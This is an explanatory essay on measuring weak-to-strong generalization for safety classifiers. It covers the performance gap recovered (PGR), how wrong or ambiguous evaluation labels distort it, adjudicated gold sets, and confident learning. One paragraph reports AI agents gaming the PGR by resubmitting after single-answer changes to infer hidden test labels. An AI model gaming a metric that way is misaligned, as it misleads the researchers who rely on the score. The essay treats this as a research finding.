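# Adjudicated gold sets for checking whether strong students correct weak safety labels

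## Weak supervisors, strong students and the labels that grade them

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable AI model trained only on a less capable model's answers to become more accurate than that model. AI safety researchers study it because people may have to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check, and having a small model supervise a large one is an easy way to set up a similar situation. Safety judgments, such as whether a request asks for help with something harmful or whether a reply is abusive, are a natural test case. When a strong model learns such judgments from a weak one, it sometimes contradicts its training labels. The disagreement may be a correction, a new mistake, or a choice between two defensible answers, and the labels in ordinary safety datasets are often too unreliable to show which.

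### The experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). It uses a labelled dataset and two language models, one small and one large, both already pretrained on a large amount of general text. The researchers fine-tune the small model, meaning they train it a little further on one task, using part of the dataset and the dataset's own labels. This model is the weak supervisor, and its predictions on examples it has not seen are the weak labels. The researchers then fine-tune the large model on only those weak labels to produce the strong student. For comparison, they fine-tune a second copy of the large model on the dataset's own labels. This copy is the strong ceiling, and it represents what the large model can do when the supervision is as good as the dataset allows.

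All three models then take the same test. The label against which the researchers grade each answer is the evaluation label. Burns and colleagues call it ground truth, as most of the field does, though in practice it is whatever label the dataset came with. They combine the three scores into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student score} - \text{weak score}}{\text{ceiling score} - \text{weak score}}$$

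Suppose the weak supervisor gets 70% of the test right, the student 76% and the ceiling 90%. The student has closed 6 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.30. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. The PGR can fall outside that range, and it is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor. It is also more sensitive when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow. One extra point for the student raises the PGR by 0.05 if the ceiling is at 90%, but by 0.25 if the ceiling is at 74%.

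Burns and colleagues ran the experiment with models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language benchmarks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. On reward modelling, where a model has to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, the figure was typically closer to a tenth. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences after a week of tuning earlier methods, while nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude reached 0.97 in five days. One of the agents' best ideas then gave no clear gain on a production-scale model. The agents also found ways to game the PGR, which measures only agreement with the evaluation labels. They changed a single answer, resubmitted, and worked out the test label from whether the PGR rose or fell.

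### Why a student contradicts its supervisor

Training pushes the student to match the weak labels, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, the student should imitate the labels perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. They expect better because a large model pretrained on a great deal of text probably already represents the difference between, for example, a threat and a joke, so the weak labels only have to indicate which difference the task is about. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports this with a theoretical argument and with tests on hundreds of checkpoints, the saved stages of a model's training. Without pretraining, the student does not outperform its weak supervisor.

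Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) give a more exact account in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. If an example with a wrong weak label has many close neighbours with correct labels, and the student tends to give neighbouring inputs the same answer, then the student can copy the mistake only by getting many of the neighbours wrong too. It fits the weak labels better overall by ignoring the mistake. This requires a condition they call expansion, which is roughly that any sizeable set of mislabelled examples has a proportionately large set of correctly labelled neighbours. For example, a weak supervisor might mark "How do I kill a frozen program?" as unsafe because of one word, but correctly label a hundred questions about closing, stopping and restarting programs. A student that represents all of these as the same kind of question will tend to call the mislabelled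 one safe as well.

The measurements partly fit this account. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to memorise them. But the students still copied many errors. Agreement between student and supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the two share some wrong answers. Longer training could make the copying worse. On reward modelling, where the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a similar pattern in a mathematical analysis of small convolutional networks with plentiful data, where the student corrects labels early and further training can undo some of the benefit.

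Theory gives some support to treating a student's disagreement with its supervisor as a good sign in itself. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Charikar and colleagues tie the student's gain to how far it departs from its supervisor. They prove this for regression, where the answer is a number, and expect a similar result for classification, with extra terms. But the theory depends on each input having a true answer. Lang and colleagues, for instance, assume one correct label for every input. A safety dataset may contain items with no such label, and a bound on the student's error does not mean much for those items.

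### An early experiment on safety labels

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) applied the experiment to safety tasks in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*. This early work used GPT-1 and two sizes of GPT-2, which are tiny by the standards of 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models would do. But the data and arithmetic are simple enough to examine in detail.

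In the safety task, the models classified prompts as safe or unsafe, with GPT-2 small supervising GPT-2 medium. The weak supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863. The student therefore recovered 0.025 of the 0.138 gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, a PGR of 0.181. Ye and colleagues then trained several weak supervisors on different random samples of the data and combined their votes on each label. The weak score rose to 0.731 and the student's to 0.754, but the PGR fell to 0.174 because the supervisor gained slightly more than the student.

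The unsafe prompts came from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions for testing whether models refuse, and S-Eval, an automatically generated safety test suite. These collections held too few safe prompts, so Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write safe and useful ones. They ended up with 6,421 unsafe and 5,047 safe prompts. A prompt's label therefore largely reflects where the prompt came from. Ye and colleagues do not describe anyone checking the labels against a written definition of "unsafe".

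Even so, most of the labels are probably right. The ChatGPT prompts that the paper lists cover topics such as music festivals and the World Bank, and it is hard to imagine anyone objecting to them. The paper's one example of an unsafe prompt, which asks how to quickly build a website that automatically plays adult videos, is less clear-cut. The ceiling model declined to answer. The other two models answered, and Ye and colleagues count that against them. But adult websites are legal in many countries, so the label looks doubtful under a guideline that concerns harm to other people, though it holds under one that rules out sexual content.

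The ceiling model, trained on the dataset's own labels, scored 0.863, so it still disagreed with about 14% of the evaluation labels. Many of those disagreements must be the model's mistakes, but some may be mistakes in the labels, and the published scores are not enough to tell which are which.

For toxicity, the grader was Perspective API, an automated tool for flagging abusive comments. It scored the models' continuations of short texts from a dataset that Samuel Gehman and colleagues introduced in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues had adopted the tool because they had far too much text for human annotators, and they warned that such tools are imperfect and biased.

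Lower scores are better on this scale. Ye and colleagues report an average of 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. By their own formula, the PGR is (0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259), or about 0.63. They report 0.373, which is 0.022 / 0.059, the share of the gap that the student did *not* recover. The toxicity result is therefore considerably better than the reported PGR suggests.

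It is better, at least by the scores Perspective gave when Ye and colleagues ran the test, but those scores change over time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that when the same RealToxicityPrompts texts were rescored in February 2023, their average toxicity was 34% lower than before. The grading also can't be repeated after December 31, 2026, the date Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives for the end of the service. The unsafe-prompt task is easier to audit because each prompt has a label that a person can read and dispute.

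### Three verdicts on an override

An override is a test item on which the strong student's answer differs from the weak supervisor's. When there are only two labels, overrides account for the whole difference between the two models' scores, because on every other item both models are right or both are wrong. In the pilot, the student led by 0.025, or 25 items in every 1,000. That lead could come from 25 overrides that all match the evaluation labels, or from 225 overrides, of which 125 match and 100 do not. Ye and colleagues do not report how many overrides there were.

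A careful reader of an override can reach one of three verdicts. The invented cases that illustrate them are based on a hypothetical guideline under which a prompt is unsafe if a helpful answer would assist someone in harming or wronging another person.

When a student disagrees with its weak supervisor, the student may be right. For example, the supervisor marks a question about killing a frozen program as unsafe, while the student marks it as safe, which fits the guideline.

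In another case, the student replaces the weak supervisor's correct label with a wrong one. A user wants a warm, chatty message that will persuade an elderly aunt to share her bank PIN. The supervisor marks the prompt unsafe, but the student marks it safe, perhaps because the wording is friendly.

For other items, either label is defensible. Suppose a parent asks how to read a fifteen-year-old's messages without the teenager noticing. One annotator sees a parent looking after a child, and another sees covert surveillance of someone with a claim to privacy. The word "wronging" in the guideline does not settle which label is right. If the supervisor marks this prompt unsafe and the student marks it safe, the student has not corrected an error.

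The score reflects none of these differences. The test set has one evaluation label per item, and whichever model matches it gets the point.

| Verdict after careful reading | Evaluation label matches the student | Evaluation label matches the weak supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | The student gets the point for a real correction | Label error: the student loses the point despite a real correction |
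| Weak supervisor right | Label error: the student gets the point for a new mistake | The student loses the point for a real mistake |
| Either label defensible | The student gets the point with nothing corrected | The student loses the point with nothing done wrong |

A file of test results shows only which column an item belongs to, not which row, and counting matched and unmatched overrides does not identify the row. Wrong evaluation labels can therefore raise or lower the PGR, depending on which items they affect.

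Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related limit in a simpler setting, with numerical answers, squared error and a linear student. In one of their examples, *u*, *z* and *v* are independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor's answer is 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student cannot represent *v*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*. Suppose the truth is either ½*u* + *v* or its opposite, −½*u* − *v*. In the first case, the supervisor's mean squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so dropping *v* makes the student less accurate than the supervisor. In the second, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so dropping *v* makes it more accurate. The inputs, the supervisor's answers and the student's answers are the same in both cases.

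Li and Cai conclude that, in the worse of the two cases, no method without clean labels can do better than chance at telling whether the student gained. Their theorem is about linear regression and does not apply directly to safety classification. But I think any comparison between a weak supervisor and a strong student has the same problem, because the two models' answers alone cannot show which is right, and an evaluation label helps only to the extent that it is clean.

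### Label errors, ambiguous items and gold sets

A label error is a label that careful annotators applying the stated guideline would reject. An item is ambiguous if such annotators, applying the same guideline, still defend different labels for it. Errors can be corrected, but an ambiguous item has no right label, and picking one by majority vote just hides the dispute.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, separated labelling errors from legitimate disagreement in a workable way by asking annotators for reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 natural language inference items, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who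 had given it still stood by an explanation for it.

In one item, the first sentence puts the price of a newspaper insert at as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second puts it at as much as $5. One annotator had answered that the second follows from the first, but on rereading, all four annotators rejected that label, including the one who had given it. Two had answered "neither", because the text gives only the low end of the price, and everybody accepted this. The annotator who had answered "contradiction" withdrew it, but two others still found it reasonable. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count that label as an error because its own annotator rejected it, whereas a rule based on the other annotators' judgment would have kept it. Of the 500 items, 188 had a label that its own annotator rejected on rereading, and after those labels were removed, the items still averaged 1.5 accepted labels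 each. These results show errors and real ambiguity in the same data, but the rates do not carry over to an ordinary dataset because the items came from a pool already known for disagreement.

Safety labels also contain a mixture of errors and ambiguous items. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, trace disagreement among safety annotators to three sources. Some annotators misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's question instead of the reply. Sometimes the policy is open to interpretation, as when a ban on offensive language leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote some in a lesson. And sometimes annotators disagree about what is harmful. Misunderstandings produce label errors, while loose wording and differing values produce ambiguous items. Oesterling and colleagues add that the last two sources can be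 hard to tell apart, since clarifying a policy often means choosing whose values it will follow.

In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), annotators of Reddit comments sorted their own disagreements by cause. After they corrected their mistakes and set aside compatible answers, most of the remaining disagreements were cases in which each side accepted the other's reading as valid. The exercise covered only 47 English comments.

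Ambiguity in this sense depends on the guideline, and a sharper guideline can remove it. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses the word differently, calling an item ambiguous when its label changes between a strict and a lenient labelling protocol. Such an item might have a clear label under each protocol.

Adjudication settles an item's label through a further, better-informed judgment after earlier labels conflict or come into doubt. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which deals with errors in AI-written medical text, uses it to find out whether an annotator missed something, entered the wrong label or truly disagrees. An adjudicated gold set is a test set whose labels adjudicators have settled, with the ambiguous items marked. With such a set, a researcher can place every override in its row of the table, compute the PGR on the items that have a right answer, and report the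 rest separately.

Researchers recheck evaluation labels in three main ways. The first is to run an algorithm over the dataset to flag labels that look wrong, usually by comparing each label with the predictions of a model that did not train on that item. This takes little effort and covers the whole dataset, but it only identifies possible errors, and the model's blind spots affect which labels it flags. The second is to keep only the high-agreement subset, the items on which all or nearly all annotators or label sources agree. This removes many disputed labels, but may also remove the hard items on which an override would be most interesting. The third is to have experts reread and adjudicate the items. This is the slowest method, but the only one that can produce all three verdicts on an override.

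## How wrong evaluation labels change the measured recovery

Wrong evaluation labels change the models' scores, but they do not always change the PGR. Random errors leave the PGR the same on average. Errors that the strong ceiling has learned to reproduce can lower or raise it, depending on how many the student also reproduces. The formulas are for items with one right answer out of two, so a researcher has to remove ambiguous items from the test set first.

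### Random errors

Suppose that a share *e* of the evaluation labels is wrong, and that the errors have nothing to do with which items a model gets right. A model with true accuracy *a* then earns points in two ways. It earns one when its answer and the label are both right, which happens on a share *a*(1 − *e*) of the items. It also earns one when its answer and the label are both wrong, because with only two labels they must then match. That happens on a share (1 − *a*)*e*. The measured accuracy *m* is the sum:

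$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = (1-2e)\,a + e$$

*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) gives the matching result for error counts. When both labels are equally likely to be flipped, correcting for the flips only rescales and shifts the ordinary error count.

With 10% of the labels wrong, true accuracies of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 for the supervisor, student and ceiling become 0.66, 0.74 and 0.82. The student's lead over its supervisor shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, and the ceiling's lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16. The PGR is 0.50 either way. This holds for any *e* below one half, since subtracting one score from another removes the added *e*, and dividing removes the factor 1 − 2*e*:

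$$\frac{(1-2e)(a_{\text{student}}-a_{\text{weak}})}{(1-2e)(a_{\text{ceiling}}-a_{\text{weak}})} = \frac{a_{\text{student}}-a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}}-a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Random label errors lower the score of any model that is right more than half the time, but they cannot explain why a student recovers only a small part of the gap.

Random errors in the evaluation labels do make the PGR less precise. They shrink the student's lead but leave it about as noisy as before, because the number of overrides does not depend on the evaluation labels. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 items the student's true lead of 100 comes from 200 overrides, of which 150 are right and 50 are wrong. If 100 labels are wrong at random, the lead falls to 80 on average, and it typically varies by about 8 in either direction depending on which overrides have wrong labels. If the ceiling's lead is 160, this variation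 alone shifts the PGR by about 0.05. To match the precision of perfect labels, a test set with 10% random errors needs about 1.6 times as many items, and one with 25% needs four times as many.

### Errors that favour one label

Safety labels may be wrong more often in one direction. Cautious annotators, for example, might mark many safe prompts as unsafe but few unsafe prompts as safe. Suppose a test has 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts, and 100 of the safe ones, chosen at random, are labeled "unsafe". The supervisor gets 350 prompts of each kind right. The student gets 450 safe and 350 unsafe prompts right, so it improves only by flagging fewer safe prompts. The ceiling gets 450 of each kind right. The true scores are 700, 800 and 900, which give a PGR of 0.50. The measured scores are 660, 720 and 820, which give a PGR of only 0.38, because the label errors all fall on safe prompts, where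 the student made its whole gain.

A different score avoids this problem. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, study the balanced error, which is the average of a model's error rates on the two classes. Let α be the share of "unsafe" labels that belong to safe prompts, and β the share of "safe" labels that belong to unsafe prompts. If the chance of a wrong label depends only on the prompt's true class, then

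$$\text{measured balanced error} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\times\text{true balanced error} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

This has the same form as the formula for random errors, so the PGR is again correct. In the example, the measured balanced accuracies (one minus the balanced error) are 0.667, 0.750 and 0.833, and the PGR is 0.50. Menon and colleagues prove the same for AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. They also prove that no other weighted sum of the two error rates has this property in general. Researchers who suspect one-sided label errors therefore have good reason to also report the PGR on balanced accuracy.

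One-sided label errors can change which of two models scores higher on ordinary accuracy. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that wrong labels are certain to preserve the ranking of every pair of models only if the errors are equally likely for every item and in every direction. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that the best possible classifier still gets the highest score as long as, in each class, the right label remains more common than any wrong one. This guarantee does not cover the PGR, which compares three imperfect models and depends on the size of the gaps between their scores.

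### Errors that depend on the item

Even within one class, errors in safety labels are unlikely to be random. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, asked 857 American adults to judge whether each of 56 social media posts was hate speech. The posts mentioned eight social groups. Participants who rated a group as more competent labelled more of the posts about it as hateful, about 3% more for each point on an eight-point scale. Trained annotators had already disagreed about these posts, so many may be ambiguous rather than mislabelled. But if labels and a model's accuracy both depend on which group a post is about, the label errors and the model's answers are not independent.

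The general case needs one more quantity for each model: *r*, the share of the mislabelled items that the model gets right. On a mislabelled item, a right answer costs the model a point and a wrong answer earns it one. The measured accuracy is therefore *a* − *er* + *e*(1 − *r*), which rearranges to

$$a = m + e(2r-1)$$

If a model is right on half of the mislabelled items, its losses and gains cancel, and its score needs no correction. A model that is right on more than half is better than its score suggests, and one that is right on fewer is worse. If the errors are random, *r* equals *a*, and the formula reduces to the first one.

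Consider a test of 1,000 items, 100 of them mislabelled, with true scores of 700, 800 and 900 and a true PGR of 0.50. The measured PGR depends on how the three models do on the 100 mislabelled items:

| Supervisor right on | Student right on | Ceiling right on | Measured scores | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 80 | 90 | 660, 740, 820 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 80 | 40 | 660, 740, 920 | 0.31 |
| 70 | 40 | 40 | 660, 820, 920 | 0.62 |
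| 40 | 40 | 40 | 720, 820, 920 | 0.50 |

The first row shows the random case. In the second, the ceiling reproduces 60 of the 100 label errors. On the mislabeled items, it loses 40 points for right answers and gains 60 for wrong ones, so it scores 920 instead of 900. The other two models lose points because they are mostly right on these items. The student's measured PGR is 0.31, and cleaning the labels would raise it to 0.50. In the third row, the student reproduces the same 60 errors. Its measured score rises to 820, and cleaning the labels would lower its PGR from 0.62 to 0.50.

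If the student is right on 80 mislabelled items and the supervisor on 70, the student has made ten more corrections than new mistakes on those items. For each of those ten, the student loses a point and the supervisor gains one, so the student's true lead of 100 is measured as 80. If the student is right on only 40, the supervisor is ahead by 30 on the mislabelled items, and the same true lead is measured as 160.

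As long as the ceiling still outscores the supervisor, the measured PGR is too low exactly when

$$r_{\text{student}} - r_{\text{weak}} > \text{true PGR} \times (r_{\text{ceiling}} - r_{\text{weak}})$$

If the supervisor is right on 70 of the mislabelled items and the ceiling on 40, the error in the measured PGR changes direction when the student is right on 55. The student then scores 790, and the PGR is again 0.50. So even when the ceiling has learned label errors, the student's recovery is not necessarily better than it looks. The error rate alone doesn't determine whether the measured PGR is too high or too low either. To correct a PGR, a researcher needs to know how each of the three models answered the mislabelled items.

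### Why the ceiling may learn the annotators' habits

The ceiling model is best placed to learn the errors in the evaluation labels because it trains on labels from the same source. Suppose the annotators marked every prompt that mentions a knife as unsafe, even requests for help with carving a chicken. The ceiling model would train on many such labels, and repeating the mistake on the test would raise its score. It cannot learn to reproduce an annotator's misclicks, because nothing in the prompt predicts them.

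The student does not train on the dataset's labels, but its supervisor does, and the supervisor can pass on a habit simple enough for a small model to learn. If all three models pick up the habit equally, as in the last row of the table, each gains the same number of points and the PGR does not change. The PGR is too low when the habit is too subtle for the supervisor and only the ceiling model learns it.

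A test of factual consistency (whether one text agrees with another) gives fairly direct evidence that models learn errors from their training labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compares scores before and after the evaluation labels were corrected. Large language models that were only prompted generally scored higher on the corrected labels, but smaller models fine-tuned on the original labels did not follow this trend. The paper suggests that the fine-tuned models had learned the original labels' rate of "inconsistent", which was higher than the rate in the corrected labels. A safety ceiling could similarly learn how readily a group of annotators calls something unsafe. But the two kinds of model also differed in size and design, whereas a student and its ceiling are copies of the same model.

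*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) compares 34 image classifiers on test images for which crowd workers had agreed on a different label from the original. When the models were graded on the original, wrong labels, the large model NASNet ranked first and the much smaller ResNet-18 ranked last. On the corrected labels, NASNet fell to 29th and ResNet-18 rose to first. The ranking on the whole test set hardly changed, because these images were a small part of it.

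Northcutt and colleagues think larger models may have learned systematic label errors that smaller ones could not. They also name two other possible causes. Developers may have tuned the models to score well on the flawed labels, and correcting the test labels makes them less like the training labels. The way they chose the images may also have contributed, because a ResNet-50 model helped flag the suspect labels, and the corrected label was one the algorithm had proposed and workers had accepted. This probably favours ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and similar models such as ResNet-18.

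Models can also learn the habits of individual annotators. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested models on questions from annotators whose work was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was up to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. The annotators had written the questions, which shows more of a person's habits than choosing labels does. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training and test sets. In a safety dataset, this would reduce how much a ceiling model's score rises from learning one person's habits, but it would not help with habits that all the annotators share.

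Some shared habits are unwritten conventions. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) lists unstated annotation conventions as one reason a model not trained on a dataset can do worse than one that was. Accuracy recovered once the instructions stated the convention, which was one sign of this. If a safety dataset has such conventions, the ceiling model can learn them from thousands of labels, while a careful annotator who has only the written guideline might reject the same labels.

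The hate speech research is harder to interpret. Davani and colleagues also trained a classifier on labels from trained annotators. It made more mistakes on posts about groups that ordinary language associates with coldness and incompetence, and the annotators had disagreed more about those groups too. But the study counted any departure from the annotators' majority label as a mistake, so the result does not show that the classifier had copied their errors. Finding *r* for a safety ceiling requires adjudicating the test labels and checking the ceiling's answers on the mislabeled items.

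### Which of its supervisor's mistakes a student copies

The student's *r* depends partly on which of the supervisor's mistakes it copies. Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial weak labels. For each dataset, they flipped enough of the original labels to match the error rate of a real weak supervisor. In one version they flipped labels at random. In others they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, or the items on which the ceiling was least confident or most confidently correct.

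The PGR varied widely even though the error rate was always the same. The student learned errors that followed prompt length much sooner than it learned a real supervisor's errors. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout training.

A simpler experiment on SciQ, a set of science questions, helps explain the difference. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal representation of each question. The supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce it exactly, and the student barely improved on it. When random flips produced the same error rate instead, the student became much more accurate than its labels. Burns and colleagues then added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student reached roughly the accuracy that supervisor had before the flips, so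 it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

In another experiment, every prompt included a sentence with the supervisor's answer, to make imitation as easy as possible. With ordinary fine-tuning, the average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks.

A weak supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how many of the student's overrides will be corrections. The student has a good chance of correcting scattered mistakes, but if the supervisor marks every prompt containing the word "kill" as unsafe, the student may learn the same rule and fail to override the labels that most need correcting. Because the two can share errors in this way, their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right.

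*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on a large language model's labels picks up some kinds of mistake more readily than others. The task was to find names in text and classify what they refer to. The paper compared the two models' errors on the same test texts. The larger model had also made an error in 79% of the cases where the fine-tuned model missed a name, and in 55% of the cases where the fine-tuned model gave a name the wrong type. Some of this overlap probably comes from names that are hard for any model, rather than from copying.

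Li and Cai give an exact version of the same idea in their linear setting. A student keeps the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and drops the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the larger part of the error.

Burns and colleagues treated the dataset's labels as correct, so their experiments cannot reveal errors in the evaluation labels. If an original label was wrong, flipping it produced the right one, which they then counted as an error. This probably happened most often in the version that flipped the items on which the ceiling was least confident. The results do suggest that a ceiling trained on flawed labels would average out many of the random errors and learn the regular ones, since it is also a strong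 model learning from imperfect supervision. But Burns and colleagues varied only the student's labels, so they did not test this.

### When a student corrects its supervisor

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan use the term pseudolabel correction for a student that makes fewer errors than the weak labels it learned from. Their argument, that a student cannot copy a wrong label without also getting its correctly labelled neighbours wrong, leads to a limit on the student's error. For one class of items, let α now be the share of weak labels that are wrong and *d* the share of items on which the student overrides its supervisor. Let *c* measure how closely the wrongly and correctly labelled items neighbour each other. If the student always gives neighbouring items the same answer, and the theorem's other conditions hold, then

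$$\text{student's error} \le d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

Without information about neighbours, the limit would be *d* + α, because the student could copy every wrong label and override only correct ones. A higher *c* rules out more of this behaviour. The formula guarantees that the student beats its supervisor only if the override rate *d* is less than 1.5*c*α.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews from IMDb. The supervisor was a simple rule that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if it appeared less often. The student was a linear classifier that used a pretrained model's representation of the text. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs:

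| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour measure *c* | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Wrong weak labels | 11% | 33% |
| Overrides | 12% | 29% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |

On negative reviews, the student corrected most of the rule's mistakes. On positive reviews, it overrode the rule more than twice as often and did slightly worse than the rule. These figures imply that about four in five of its overrides on negative reviews were corrections, compared with only about half on positive reviews. The estimates are rough because the figures in each column may come from different runs. In a safety test, overrides from "unsafe" to "safe" could likewise be mostly corrections while overrides from "safe" to "unsafe" are not, so it makes sense to count the two separately.

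*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) extends, under fewer assumptions, the link that Charikar and colleagues found between a student's gain and its disagreement with its supervisor. The result concerns expected losses and does not imply that when a student overrides its supervisor more often, a larger share of the overrides are corrections. A student may also disagree with its supervisor for reasons other than knowing better. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a linear student that has the same capacity as its supervisor but trains on too few labelled examples to reproduce it exactly.

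The film review experiment has the same limitation as the one by Burns and colleagues, because Lang and colleagues use IMDb's labels both to find the rule's mistakes and to grade the student. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that at least 2.9% of the labels in IMDb's test set are wrong. The student's error on negative reviews was only 4%, so if the labels in this experiment were about as unreliable, wrong labels may account for a good part of that error.

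## Algorithmic searches for label errors in safety datasets

To produce the 2.9% figure for IMDb, an algorithm first flagged 1,310 of the 25,000 test labels as suspicious, and crowd workers then read only those. Safety researchers have reason to work this way because reading everything is expensive. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* that ten sets of judgments on Civil Comments, about two million online comments rated for toxicity, would cost roughly two million dollars. An algorithm cuts the reading to a small part of the dataset, but it has to compare the labels with something, usually either the predictions of a model trained on the same labels or the labels of similar items.

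### Confident learning

The algorithm behind the IMDb figure was confident learning, which requires only the dataset's labels and a model that gives each item a probability for every possible label (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, *Confident Learning*, 2019).

The probabilities must be out-of-sample, meaning the model did not train on the item it is rating. A model that had seen the item could have memorised its label, right or wrong. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang therefore split the data into four parts, train a model on three of them and use it to rate the fourth. They repeat this until every item has probabilities.

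Suppose a dataset has ten prompts, and the model gives them these probabilities of being unsafe:

| Given label | Probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| Unsafe (5 prompts) | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.10 |
| Safe (5 prompts) | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.80 |

The 0.10 in the first row is for the question about killing a frozen program, which an annotator wrongly marked unsafe. The 0.80 in the second row is for the message meant to get an aunt's bank PIN, which was wrongly marked safe. The 0.35 is for the parent who wants to read a teenager's messages, where either label is defensible.

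The next step is to set a threshold for each label. It is the average probability that the model gives to a label on the items that carry it:

$$t_j = \text{average of } \hat{p}(j \mid x) \text{ over all items } x \text{ with the given label } j$$

The threshold for "unsafe" is 0.72, the average of the first row. The threshold for "safe" is 0.70, the average of one minus each number in the second row. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would work badly with a model that is overconfident about one label. Here, overconfidence about "unsafe" also raises the threshold for "unsafe".

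The algorithm then counts how often each given label occurs with each probable label. A prompt is probably unsafe if its probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.72, and probably safe if its probability of "safe" is at least 0.70. If a prompt reaches more than one threshold, the algorithm uses the label with the highest probability. If it reaches none, the algorithm leaves it out of the count.

| Given label | Probably safe | Probably unsafe | Left out |
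|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 4 | 0 |

To estimate the error rate, the algorithm scales each row of the table so that its total matches the number of items with that label. Only four of the five "safe" prompts are in the table, so the one suspected error among them counts as 1.25 errors. The "unsafe" row is complete, so its one suspected error still counts as 1. The estimate is 2.25 errors in ten labels, or 22.5%.

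Finally, the algorithm ranks the items from lowest to highest margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. The frozen program comes first at 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, the bank PIN second at 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60, and the parent's question third at 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. A researcher who uses the estimate to decide how many suspects to take will pick the first two, which are the two real errors.

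### Habits and ambiguous items

The example works because the model happened to be right about both errors and unsure about the ambiguous prompt. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that the table identifies all the wrong labels and no others if the model's probabilities are good enough and correct labels are common enough. Their proof assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class. For example, a truly safe prompt might have a 10% chance of being marked unsafe, but that chance must be the same whether the prompt is about gardening or knives. In their main tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, they flipped labels at fixed rates for each class, so the assumption was true by design.

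If the assumption holds for a safety test, balanced accuracy gives the right PGR despite the label errors, so a researcher who wants the PGR hardly needs to look for them. The search matters most when errors depend on the item, but the proof does not apply in that case.

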